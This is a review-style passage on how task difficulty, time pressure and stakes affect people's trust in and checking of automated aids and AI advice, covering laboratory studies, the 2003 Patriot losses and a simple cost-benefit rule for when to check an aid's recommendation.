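Difficulty can make people depend on advice even when they have time to think. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report that participants in two of their earlier studies could often tell when to follow an AI on easy decisions, but followed far too much wrong advice on difficult ones. They argue that a recommendation alone does not help people understand a difficult decision, so those who are very unsure have little choice but to accept the AI's answer.

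Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested the effect of difficulty with simple shapes. Students had up to two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were clearly one or the other, and some were in between. An aid suggested an answer and was right either 82% of the time or 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

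In the first experiment, 36 students worked in separate sessions with each aid and with no aid. Their accuracy was about eight percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong on difficult shapes, and about four points higher on easy ones. In a second experiment, another 36 students used the aids in random order, and the gap was clear on difficult shapes but not significant on easy ones. Correct advice therefore helped more and wrong advice hurt more when the shapes were hard to judge.

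Zhang and colleagues also compared how people performed with and without an aid. In the second experiment, the more reliable aid made students more accurate on difficult shapes than they were alone. In the first, the improvement was only about one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Correct advice never made people significantly more efficient overall at reaching their answers. Wrong advice made them less efficient, but in the first experiment only on the easy shapes.

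The first experiment may also understate reliance on difficult shapes. The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the reliable aid gave wrong advice on those shapes. They took the low scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but a student who worked hard and usually followed the aid would have scored just as low. The exclusions may therefore have removed the people who relied on the aid most.

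Difficult tasks under a deadline seem especially hard for people who readily follow advice. Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed the half of their participants who most often followed bad recommendations. On difficult puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55% when the AI's recommendation came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

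In the alien puzzles, the AI was as likely to be right on difficult puzzles as on easy ones. Outside the laboratory, cases that are hard for people may also be hard for the aid. A ten-year-old photo, for example, gives both the border officer and face-matching software less useful information. If the software's accuracy falls as far as hers, she has no reason to rely on the software more when the photo is old.

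### Trust against self-confidence

Difficult tasks and deadlines can lower people's confidence in themselves, which can make them rely more on an aid even if their opinion of it hasn't improved. Lee and Moray proposed in the early 1990s that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. Gao and Lee later built a model on this comparison. A border officer checking faces against old photos may therefore start deferring to software that she trusts no more than before.

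People compare the aid with how good they believe they are, so difficulty should raise reliance only if they notice it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Schwark and colleagues found that people used an aid more in a visual search when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, whether or not it was. Conversely, someone who overrates her ability to match faces may keep overruling the software even when the photos are old and she is mostly guessing.

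Difficulty may also protect people's trust in an aid, which they compare with their confidence in themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found an aid's errors damage trust more on easy tasks, because people notice them. On a difficult case, the officer may not discover that the software was wrong, and so has no reason to trust it less. She would then lose confidence in her own judgment of old photos but keep trusting the software.

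The pathologists' results broadly fit Lee and Moray's account. Pathologists with more years of experience relied on the AI less, and so did those who had felt more confident about an image when working alone, although the effect of confidence was small and only just significant (p = 0.050). But Rosbach and colleagues did not measure trust in the AI, so their data cannot show how it compared with the pathologists' confidence in themselves.

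Experts who felt more confident in the aided round relied on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to follow it. It is at least as likely that following the AI made experts more confident, because they rated their confidence as they submitted each estimate and may have felt surer when their figure was close to the AI's. If so, confidence after advice is a poor guide to whether someone has checked the advice.

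### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system, which tracks objects by radar and classifies them, had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

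The official board of inquiry, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, identified several contributing factors. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had trained to recognize general types of threat, with too little attention to false alarms. They sent an electronic request for identification but got no reply from the Tornado, probably because its equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft in the area. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

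On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, said that operators had learnt to trust the software, and called for them to have more control. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later attributed the losses partly to uncritical trust in automation.

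That interpretation is plausible, but the British board's findings do not establish it. The Tornado's silence seemed to confirm the system's classification, and the crew had little other information to challenge it with. They also believed that a missile was heading towards them. Even a crew that seriously doubted the software might have fired, because they could have been killed if they waited and the missile was real.

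## What higher stakes do to trust and checking

The Patriot crew could lose their own lives by waiting or kill a friendly aircrew by firing. Higher stakes could have made them more or less likely to follow the software, depending on which loss they had in mind. Experiments on stakes seem to contradict each other partly because researchers use "risk" for both kinds of danger and for several other things.

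### Four parts of a risk

Suppose a ski patroller decides each morning whether to open a slope, with advice from software that forecasts avalanches. Four things about the risk can change:

- How likely harm is. An avalanche is more likely after heavy snowfall.
- How severe it would be. An avalanche would kill more people on a crowded holiday than on a quiet weekday.
- Who would bear it. If the patroller skis the slope first, she risks her own life, but if she decides from an office, she risks other people's.
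- Where the danger lies. Unstable snow is dangerous whatever the software predicts, whereas a forecast designed for a different mountain is dangerous only to people who follow it.

"Stakes" refers only to severity, but in practice the four often change together. Heavy snow makes avalanches more likely and may also bury the sensors that supply the forecast. If the patroller trusts the forecast less after a storm, she may be worried about the avalanche or about the sensors, but only worry about the sensors reflects her judgement of the aid.

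Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, distinguish situational risk, which comes from the circumstances, from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular partner. In the research they reviewed, people who perceived more relational risk trusted the automation much less. This is nearly true by definition, because a patroller who thinks it dangerous to follow the software will also say she does not trust it. They report that situational risk also affects how much people rely on automation, but experiments have found effects in opposite directions.

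### Creating stakes in a laboratory

Researchers cannot put volunteers in real danger, so they need a substitute, and the easiest is a cover story. In a computer task named Convoy Leader, participants choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city, and a bad choice would send imaginary soldiers into an ambush. A story can describe a loss of any size, but participants lose nothing themselves, and they differ in how seriously they take it. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students with 29 members of special operations forces on this task. The special operations members rated the situation as less risky than the students did (3.14 against 4.52 on average) and reported less workload. The same story can feel less dangerous to professionals than to the students who usually take part in experiments.

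Sato and colleagues threatened their participants with having to repeat the session, and Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley threatened theirs with a longer one. Anyone who believed the threat faced a real but small loss. When researchers use money, they know exactly how much is at stake, but they can rarely take away more than they promised to pay, and some pay everyone in full at the end. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, combined a cash incentive with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. The test adds stress but doesn't change what people lose by following bad advice.

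Virtual reality can make people fear for their own bodies even when they know the danger is not real. Earlier studies found that people react to a virtual drop, physically and emotionally, much as they would to a real one. Virtual heights, lost time and lost money all threaten the participant, whereas cover stories usually threaten someone else. Two experiments may disagree because they differ in who would bear the loss, rather than in how large it is.

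### Half a metre or seventy

Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023), in *The effect of risk on trust attitude and trust behavior*, analysed data from 65 people who used virtual-reality headsets to simulate repairing transmitter masts on another planet. A capsule carried participants to each fault, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. To fix it, they had to leave the capsule along a ramp, physically walking across the laboratory.

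Before stepping out, the participant had to make sure the ramp would hold. The planet's atmosphere could be in any of seven conditions. Six of them damaged the ramp, and each required a different protective coating. She could identify the condition from readings of electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity. Two readings were enough to confirm a harmful condition, but she needed all four to be sure the atmosphere was harmless. If she chose the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack, and unless she hurried back, she fell for a second and a half before the picture turned white. Meanwhile, a voice called out a number every 10 to 20 seconds, and she had to press a trigger whenever the number was hers.

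An aid helped with the diagnosis. For 31 participants, it reported only whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, which narrowed six harmful conditions to three. For the other 34, it named the exact condition and the ingredients of the coating. Both versions were always right, but the researchers told participants only that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. Everyone did 32 trials, in blocks of four that alternated between the two heights.

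A greater height made a fall more severe but did not change the chance that a wrong coating would break the ramp, so the experiment varied stakes in the strict sense. Participants could also reduce the danger by opening the right readings, which would reveal a wrong diagnosis.

People rated the ramp as much riskier at 70 metres, although the difference shrank as they got used to it. Their stated trust did not change with height, either on the Jian checklist or on a single rating from 0 to 100%. They checked more at 70 metres (p < 0.01), and nearly all of the increase came from the people who received a full diagnosis. The group with partial information opened about the same share of the necessary readings at both heights. These people already had to open readings to identify the condition, so they could not increase their checking as much.

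People with a full diagnosis could skip the readings, and they opened fewer as the session went on. This decline was clear at half a metre and much weaker at 70 metres. They checked less than the other group at both heights, by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. Hoesterey and Onnasch had expected the gap to disappear at 70 metres.

The full diagnosis also saved time. A trial took an average of 38.7 seconds near the ground and 42.6 seconds at height, compared with 54.2 and 55.9 seconds for people with partial information. At 70 metres, people with a full diagnosis were still 13 seconds faster per trial despite the extra checking, and they made fewer wrong diagnoses.

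Participants who received a full diagnosis checked less than those who received partial information, yet they gave their aid lower trust ratings on the Jian checklist, which both groups completed early in the session. Anyone using only those ratings to predict behavior would have expected the wrong group to check more. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that people with a full diagnosis saw themselves as supervisors with a duty to question it, while the others saw their aid as a helpful tool. By the end, the two groups gave similar ratings.

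The researchers excluded three people who never opened the readings needed to verify the aid, which probably made the effect of height look larger. Height made no difference to how much those three checked, so including them would have reduced the average difference. The researchers also report that people took longer to decide at 70 metres, but this is harder to interpret than the number of readings opened. The clock ran until a participant began to mix a coating or extended the ramp, and anyone might hesitate before extending a ramp at that height.

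Hoesterey and Onnasch describe the remaining lack of checking as inappropriate. Participants ignored an instruction but lost nothing by it, because the aid was never wrong, although they could not have known that. An aid that is wrong 9% of the time would still get through 32 trials without an error about one time in twenty. A participant can reasonably ignore that possibility when the fall would be half a metre, but has more reason to open the readings when it would be 70 metres.

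Stakes may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Participants' sense of risk faded within a single session, and a technician who climbs a real mast every day may feel little risk. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect that people would then check less, and suggest testing this by bringing the same participants back for several sessions.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Perkins and colleagues (2010) also found that people relied less on an aid when the risk was higher. According to Hoesterey and Onnasch, people doing a route-planning task followed the automated recommendation less when the cover story described greater road hazards.

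The opposing result that writers usually cite comes from the convoy task. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011, though later papers date it to 2012), Lyons and Stokes had 40 people choose routes with help from an automated map and a human adviser. The risk of attack varied by scenario. When it was high, people followed the human less often, and Lyons and Stokes infer that they relied more on the map. In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir treat this as evidence that people generally lean towards automation under risk.

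The details of the task suggest a different reading. The human adviser gave no reasons for his choice of route, and in the high-risk scenario his advice always contradicted the map's record of past attacks. People therefore had to choose between an unexplained opinion and the only evidence available. The map was also the simplest kind of aid, one that displays information and leaves the user to interpret it. Consulting it was similar to the mast technicians opening the readings. In both experiments, people facing greater danger paid more attention to the evidence and less to a bare recommendation, which came from a machine in one experiment and a person in the other.

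Participants in the convoy task reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human or the map. If Lyons and Stokes had used only a questionnaire, they would have found no effect of risk.

People sometimes receive conflicting advice from a human and a machine when lives are at stake. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems on the two aircraft told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended as instructed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend too.

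Pearson and colleagues gave the convoy task to 126 students, each of whom made a single choice. The map favoured one route, and an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Afterwards, the students rated their trust in each source, how risky the situation had seemed and how high their workload had been. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. Their trust was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk (p = 0.004). Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map, but workload did. Students who reported more workload trusted the map less (a coefficient of −0.25, p = 0.005), which is the opposite of the common claim.

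Pearson and colleagues asked a different question from Lyons and Stokes, although they present their results as a direct contrast. Lyons and Stokes made the routes more dangerous and recorded which adviser people followed. Pearson and colleagues showed everyone the same danger, then compared students who felt it strongly with students who did not. Students who worry about an imaginary convoy may also tend to respect officers. Trust could also have affected the other ratings, because students gave them all after making their choice. For example, a student might have found the decision harder because they doubted the map. The items on the workload questionnaire also correlated poorly with one another, so the workload scores were unreliable.

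Several averages in this paper seem to be mislabeled. The regression results are consistent only if perceived risk averaged 4.52, not 3.08 as printed. The mislabeling does not change the direction of any result. *Leading the Convoy* also reports an average of 4.52 for its students, which suggests that both papers describe the same students. *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids* (2016) reports the same findings, also from 126 participants, so all three papers probably use a single student sample.

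The soldiers in *Leading the Convoy* were more likely than the students to choose the route that neither adviser recommended (p = 0.011). People with enough confidence can reject both advisers, so relying less on one does not necessarily mean relying more on the other. The soldiers perceived less risk than the students, so their independence probably came from experience rather than fear of a bad outcome.

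### When the aid causes the danger

Failures of the aid may affect trust more consistently than the stakes do. In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation based on two studies, Satterfield found that trust was lower after people had experienced failures in training. Her evidence that trust falls as risk rises was mixed. An experiment therefore needs to separate the effects of stakes from those of failures, which is difficult in a realistic setting.

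A driving experiment shows the difficulty. The simulated system steers the car and keeps its speed, so the driver can watch videos but must be ready to take over. This automation acts instead of advising, although the driver still decides when to watch the road. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive the same 33 km of motorway three times, for about fifteen minutes each time.

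The first drive was in sunshine and the car behaved well. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well this drive went, although everyone received the full amount.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
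| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were large and statistically significant. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The drivers' behaviour does seem sensible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of stakes, because the high-risk drive changed several things at once. Rain makes an accident more likely. A swerve is evidence that the automation is not working properly, which is a good reason to trust it less whatever the stakes. Only the money raised the stakes without changing the danger on the road, and no group received the money without the other changes.

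The timing of the questions further increased the swerves' effect on the average trust rating. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive. On the high-risk drive, they did so 10 and 90 seconds after each of the four swerves, so the average reflects their trust shortly after a swerve.

The third drive gives some idea of how failures alone affect trust. It had no added risk, but the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about twenty seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference well within chance. Trust was 34% lower in the high-risk drive than in the low-risk one, so stronger swerves without rain or money reduced trust by about as much as all the high-risk conditions combined. Drivers who had the early failures began to regain trust within ten seconds of the second one ending,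 and their trust kept rising for some time.

The low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about order, but it does not separate the effects of the rain, the swerves and the money.

Ebinger and colleagues also cite earlier work that addresses severity more directly. In a general decision task, people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions had worse consequences. In a desk-based driving game, people took over more often in extreme situations, some of which involved bodies on the road or burning cars.

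### Life-and-death decisions

Two well-known experiments seem to show that people become less careful when someone could die. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) first let each participant see how a robot behaved in an ordinary task. They then filled the building with artificial smoke, set off fire alarms, and recorded whether the participant followed the robot's directions. All 26 participants did, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

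Everyone in the experiment faced the same emergency, with no comparison group choosing between the robot and a familiar exit under calm conditions. We therefore cannot tell whether the smoke made people more willing to follow the robot, less willing or neither. The alarms also added time pressure, which can increase reliance by itself. A robot that appears during a fire may also look like part of the building's safety equipment, which people have good reason to follow.

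Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had marked enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, but they did not know it was random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learnt whether they had been right.

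In the first experiment, which had 135 people, participants changed their answers 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, which had 423 people, participants changed their answers 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A machine that looked and behaved less like a person had almost as much influence as a humanlike one (65.1% against 67.9%).

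This is strong evidence that people will give up a fairly good judgement for worthless advice, even in a simulation they take seriously, but it doesn't show that the high stakes caused them to do so. Every participant was deciding whether to kill, and Holbrook and colleagues had no low-stakes version in which the same images showed, say, two kinds of crop. People might have changed their answers just as often in that version. The researchers also acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful.

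Uncertainty explains much of the result. Participants in the first experiment rated their confidence in their initial answers at about 55 out of 100 on average. Those who changed an answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs (49 against 66). In the second experiment, people also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is nearly guessing and believes her partner is more capable has good reason to defer, whatever the stakes. In these experiments the partner did no better than chance, but participants had no way to find that out.

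One result in these experiments comes close to a comparison of stakes. People were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilian", where accepting the robot's correction meant killing someone, than an answer of "enemy", where it meant sparing someone. People may therefore resist advice more when following it would itself cause the harm. This fits the idea that relational risk matters more than the general gravity of the situation, but a reluctance to change any decision not to act could produce the same pattern.

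A similar limitation applies to *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, in which participants tried to identify a terrorist in a group of people. When they learnt that an AI had identified person C, 35% chose C, whereas almost nobody did without the AI's verdict. Because the accusation was equally serious in both groups, the comparison shows only the influence of the advice.

Whether people defer to an AI may depend more on the kind of question than on how serious it is. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that an AI could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot wrote that they had followed it blindly. These participants had to judge what was right, whereas Holbrook's had to recall a fact about an image. People may readily defer to a machine about what is in a picture but not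 about whether a death is justified. However, the two studies also used different evidence. Written explanations do not show how often advice changed people's answers, and a participant who followed Holbrook's robot might also have written that the decision was her own.

### Avoiding algorithms and losing money

Some people respond to high stakes by rejecting an aid altogether. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it would clearly give better results. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) presented people with decisions whose consequences ranged from minor to serious. The more serious the consequences, the more often people avoided the algorithm. The researchers call this a tragedy because people reduce their chance of success most when the stakes are highest.

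Critics pointed out that the decisions also differed in subject. They included autonomous driving and dating platforms, so people might have been reacting to a dislike of self-driving cars rather than to the danger. *When it really matters* (2024), a working paper from the same university, accepts this criticism. It describes a new experiment comparing two situations that differ only in how severe the consequences are, and its full title states that aversion occurs most often when it is most harmful. Subject matter therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

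High stakes could make people check an aid when they can and abandon it when they cannot. A mast technician at 70 metres could check the aid's diagnosis by opening the readings, and still benefit from it if it was correct. Someone who must choose between an algorithm and a human expert can be cautious only by giving one of them up, and may see the human as safer. An experiment could test this by offering the same algorithm at the same stakes, with and without access to the evidence behind its answers.

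In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) studied what happens when people want to be careful but have almost nothing to check. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether each of 24 hotel reviews was genuine. The workers answered, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their answer. For some reviews, they earned 50 cents for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. For others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, which raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30.

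The threat of losing money made people slower. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But they did not use the advice consistently better. Haduong and Smith scored two abilities separately: correcting a wrong answer when the AI was right, and keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. The results depended on what else people saw:

- With no explanation of the AI's opinion, people were 6% worse at keeping right answers.
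- With a written explanation from a language model, they were 5% worse at correcting wrong answers and 8% worse at keeping right ones.
- With the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, they were better at correcting wrong answers and no worse at keeping right ones.

Haduong and Smith had predicted that the threat would help people use advice well, and they reject that prediction. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

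More time was unlikely to help participants much on this task. People can spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time without help, and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants could reread a review, but they had no booking record or other evidence to check it against. The highlighted words at least pointed to something in the review that people could judge for themselves, which may be why the threat did less damage when words were highlighted.

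A third set of reviews had a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. People then took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 seconds without a limit. They rushed more than they needed to, and their use of advice got worse. A demanding job often combines a heavy penalty for errors with a short deadline. Their combined effect is hard to predict from this task, because the penalty slowed people down while the deadline sped them up.

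### Comparing the effects

The evidence that higher stakes increase checking comes mainly from the virtual-reality experiment, which changed only the severity of a fall and let people verify the aid. No experiment described here shows that higher stakes alone raise stated trust in an aid. In the table, "not varied" means that a study had no lower-stakes version for comparison, so it cannot show whether stakes had an effect.

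| Study | Kind of stakes | Measure | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | Virtual fall from 0.5 or 70 metres | Stated trust | No change |
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | Virtual fall from 0.5 or 70 metres | Readings opened | More checking, mainly with a full diagnosis |
| Sato and colleagues' threat experiment | Threat of a repeated session | Stated trust | No clear overall effect |
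| Perkins and colleagues | Cover story about road hazards | Following route advice | Less reliance |
| Lyons and Stokes | Cover story about attacks | Choice of route | Less reliance on the human, and by inference more on the map |
| Pearson and colleagues | Cover story about attacks, not varied | Stated trust | Unknown; people who perceived more risk trusted the human more and the map no differently |
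| Satterfield | Situations of low and high risk | Trust in an autonomous teammate | Mixed |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Money, together with rain and swerving | Stated trust, takeovers and gaze | Less trust and more checking, but the cause is unclear |
| Robinette and colleagues | Staged fire, not varied | Following a robot | Unknown |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Simulated killing, not varied | Answers changed after disagreement | Unknown |
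| Filiz and colleagues | Imagined consequences, from minor to serious | Avoiding an algorithm | More avoidance |
| Haduong and Smith | Loss of 80 cents per error | Decision time | Slower decisions |
| Haduong and Smith | Loss of 80 cents per error | Use of right and wrong advice | No consistent improvement |

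## When leaning on the aid is the right choice

Experiments on workload, deadlines and stakes usually measure whether people rely on an aid more or less. Relying on it more is not necessarily a mistake, because some checks take more effort than their likely benefit justifies.

### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust in an aid is calibrated when a person's expectations of the aid match what it can do, but calibration does not settle how the person should act. A technician who knows that his aid is right 95% of the time may check every recommendation on a quiet night and none on a very busy one. His trust is equally accurate on both nights, and both policies may be sensible.

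Over-reliance means leaning on an aid more than its accuracy and the circumstances justify, and under-reliance means leaning on it less. Researchers need something easier to count, so Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, and count rejecting a right answer as under-reliance. These measures are based on outcomes, not on the policy behind them. Someone who accepts everything from an aid that is right 99% of the time scores 100% for over-reliance, although she gets only one case in a hundred wrong and may have saved hours of work.

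Another standard compares the aid's accuracy with the operator's. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes the view of Dzindolet and colleagues that it is inappropriate to distrust an aid that is more accurate than the operator or to trust one that is less accurate. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to follow the aid or the operator when they disagree, but it overlooks that people can use an aid and still catch some of its errors by checking its output.

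Under-reliance is easy to mistake for over-reliance. People who followed every recommendation from an AI would do exactly as well as the AI, so they can do worse only by spoiling more of its answers than they correct. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, but they wrongly attribute this to people following recommendations when their own judgement would have served them better. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people probably spoiled more answers than they corrected. Their aid was fairly accurate and indicated how certain it was, yet they did little better than the least efficient methods of combining two opinions would predict. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

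### A rule for when to check

A simple rule can make the trade-off explicit. It is this reference's own illustration, and not a description of how operators think.

Suppose the waterworks technician's aid recommends shutting down a pump. He can accept the recommendation or first open the pump's pressure reading. Five quantities matter:

- r is the probability that the recommendation is right.
- d is the probability that a check reveals a wrong recommendation.
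- S is the loss if he accepts a wrong recommendation.
- t is the number of seconds a check takes.
- k is the loss on his other tasks for each second he neglects them.

A check gains him something only if the recommendation is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − r, and if he then discovers the error, which has a probability of d. In that case he avoids the loss S. The average benefit of a check is therefore (1 − r) × d × S, and its cost is k × t. He should check when

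(1 − r) × d × S > k × t

Suppose an operator uses an aid that is right 95% of the time. A check takes ten seconds and catches 80% of the aid's errors, and each accepted error costs $1,000. On average, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $40. On a quiet night, each second away from other work costs $2, so a check costs $20 and the operator should make it. When a water main bursts, each second costs $6, so a check costs $60 and the operator should accept the recommendation without checking.

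Accepting during the burst loses him an average of $50 per recommendation, because one in twenty is wrong. But checking would lose him $60 in neglected work and $10 from errors he would still miss, or $70 in total. He relies on the aid more because his time has become more valuable, although the aid is no better.

### Higher stakes on one task or on all of them

Under the same rule, whether higher stakes justify a check depends on which tasks they affect. Suppose the stakes rise tenfold during the burst. If they rise only for the pump, the benefit of a check rises to $400 while its cost stays at $60, so checking is the better choice. If they rise for every task, the benefit is still $400 but the cost rises to $600, so accepting the aid's advice remains the better choice.

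| Situation | Benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | $40 | $20 | Check |
| Burst main | $40 | $60 | Accept |
| Burst main, stakes ten times higher on the pump alone | $400 | $60 | Check |
| Burst main, stakes ten times higher on every task | $400 | $600 | Accept |

This could explain why experiments disagree about stakes. In the virtual-height experiment, people checked more when they faced a longer fall, which raised the stakes on the aided diagnosis but not on the second task. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, the threat applied to every task and had no clear overall effect on trust. Because that result concerns trust rather than checking, the contrast is only suggestive. No study cited here has tested the explanation. A test would give people several tasks, raise the payment for accuracy either on the aided task alone or on all of them,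 and count the checks.

### When there is nothing to check

When the raw information is missing or there is no time to look at it, the technician must choose between the aid's judgement and his own. If all errors are equally serious, he should go with whichever is more accurate.

It can be right for an operator to rely more on a mediocre aid under heavy workload than when there is time to think. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time, and the operator is right 85% of the time when there is time to think. Operators who follow their own judgement then make 15 errors in a hundred decisions, compared with 30 if they follow the aid. If heavy workload reduces their accuracy to 65%, they make 35 errors on their own and should follow the aid.

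People who weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves make a similar choice, but they may not make it impartially. Zhang and colleagues cite work by De Vries and colleagues that found a basic bias towards trusting one's own abilities over the system's.

People may also be slow to switch. In Gao and Lee's model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, part of a person's preference carries over from one decision to the next. Suppose each new preference is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the current difference between the aid's accuracy and the person's own. The technician starts with a preference of 0.70 − 0.85, or −0.15, so he favours his own judgement. Load then cuts his accuracy to 65%, and he notices at once. The difference is now +0.05, but his preference moves only a fifth of the way towards it with each decision. Ignoring random fluctuations, it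 first turns positive at the seventh decision. The weights are invented, but with any such carry-over, a short emergency could end before he starts to follow the aid.

### Does an aid have to be 70% reliable?

Later researchers often cite a reliability of about 70% as the point below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who collected 35 published comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. In every case, people with the aid could also see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes.

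Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain Wickens and Dixon's method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon gave a comparison a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. The line that best fitted the scores crossed zero at an aid reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

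Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each difference. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, many of them the same as before. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. There would have been no crossing point to estimate without two of the studies, which were the only ones with any results in which people did worse with an aid. Both came from one research group that used similar tasks.

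Reliability also explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. In a drone simulation with several tasks, people did worse in all four comparisons with aids that were 64% reliable. When people had only a visual search to do, an aid that was 67% reliable produced some of the largest improvements in the set.

A real aid can fall above or below the 65% reliability threshold depending on which cases one counts. Rein and colleagues examined whether air traffic controllers would benefit from Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below 65% if they counted none of them.

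Wickens and Dixon asked whether people do better, on average, with an aid than without one, so even a precise threshold would not tell an operator when to rely on an aid. An aid that is right 60% of the time may be worth having if its errors take a second to spot. If an error could kill someone, every answer may need checking, even from an aid that is right 95% of the time. When checking is impossible, the relevant threshold is the operator's own accuracy, which can be above 70% one hour and below it the next.

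Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

### Published models of the choice

The published rule most similar to the checking rule is Yang's, which Schuler sets out and applies. Yang's rule assigns a positive value to each correct response to an alarm and a negative value to each error and each check, then selects the response with the highest average total. If a check always reveals the truth (d = 1), Yang's condition for checking an alarm before acting on it is the same as the rule above. Yang also allows a third response, ignoring the alarm without checking, which is best when nearly all alarms are false.

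The third response, ignoring the aid, matters under heavy workload because people who stop checking the aid's output do not necessarily start accepting it. Schuler describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which a heavier second task led people to ignore alarms.

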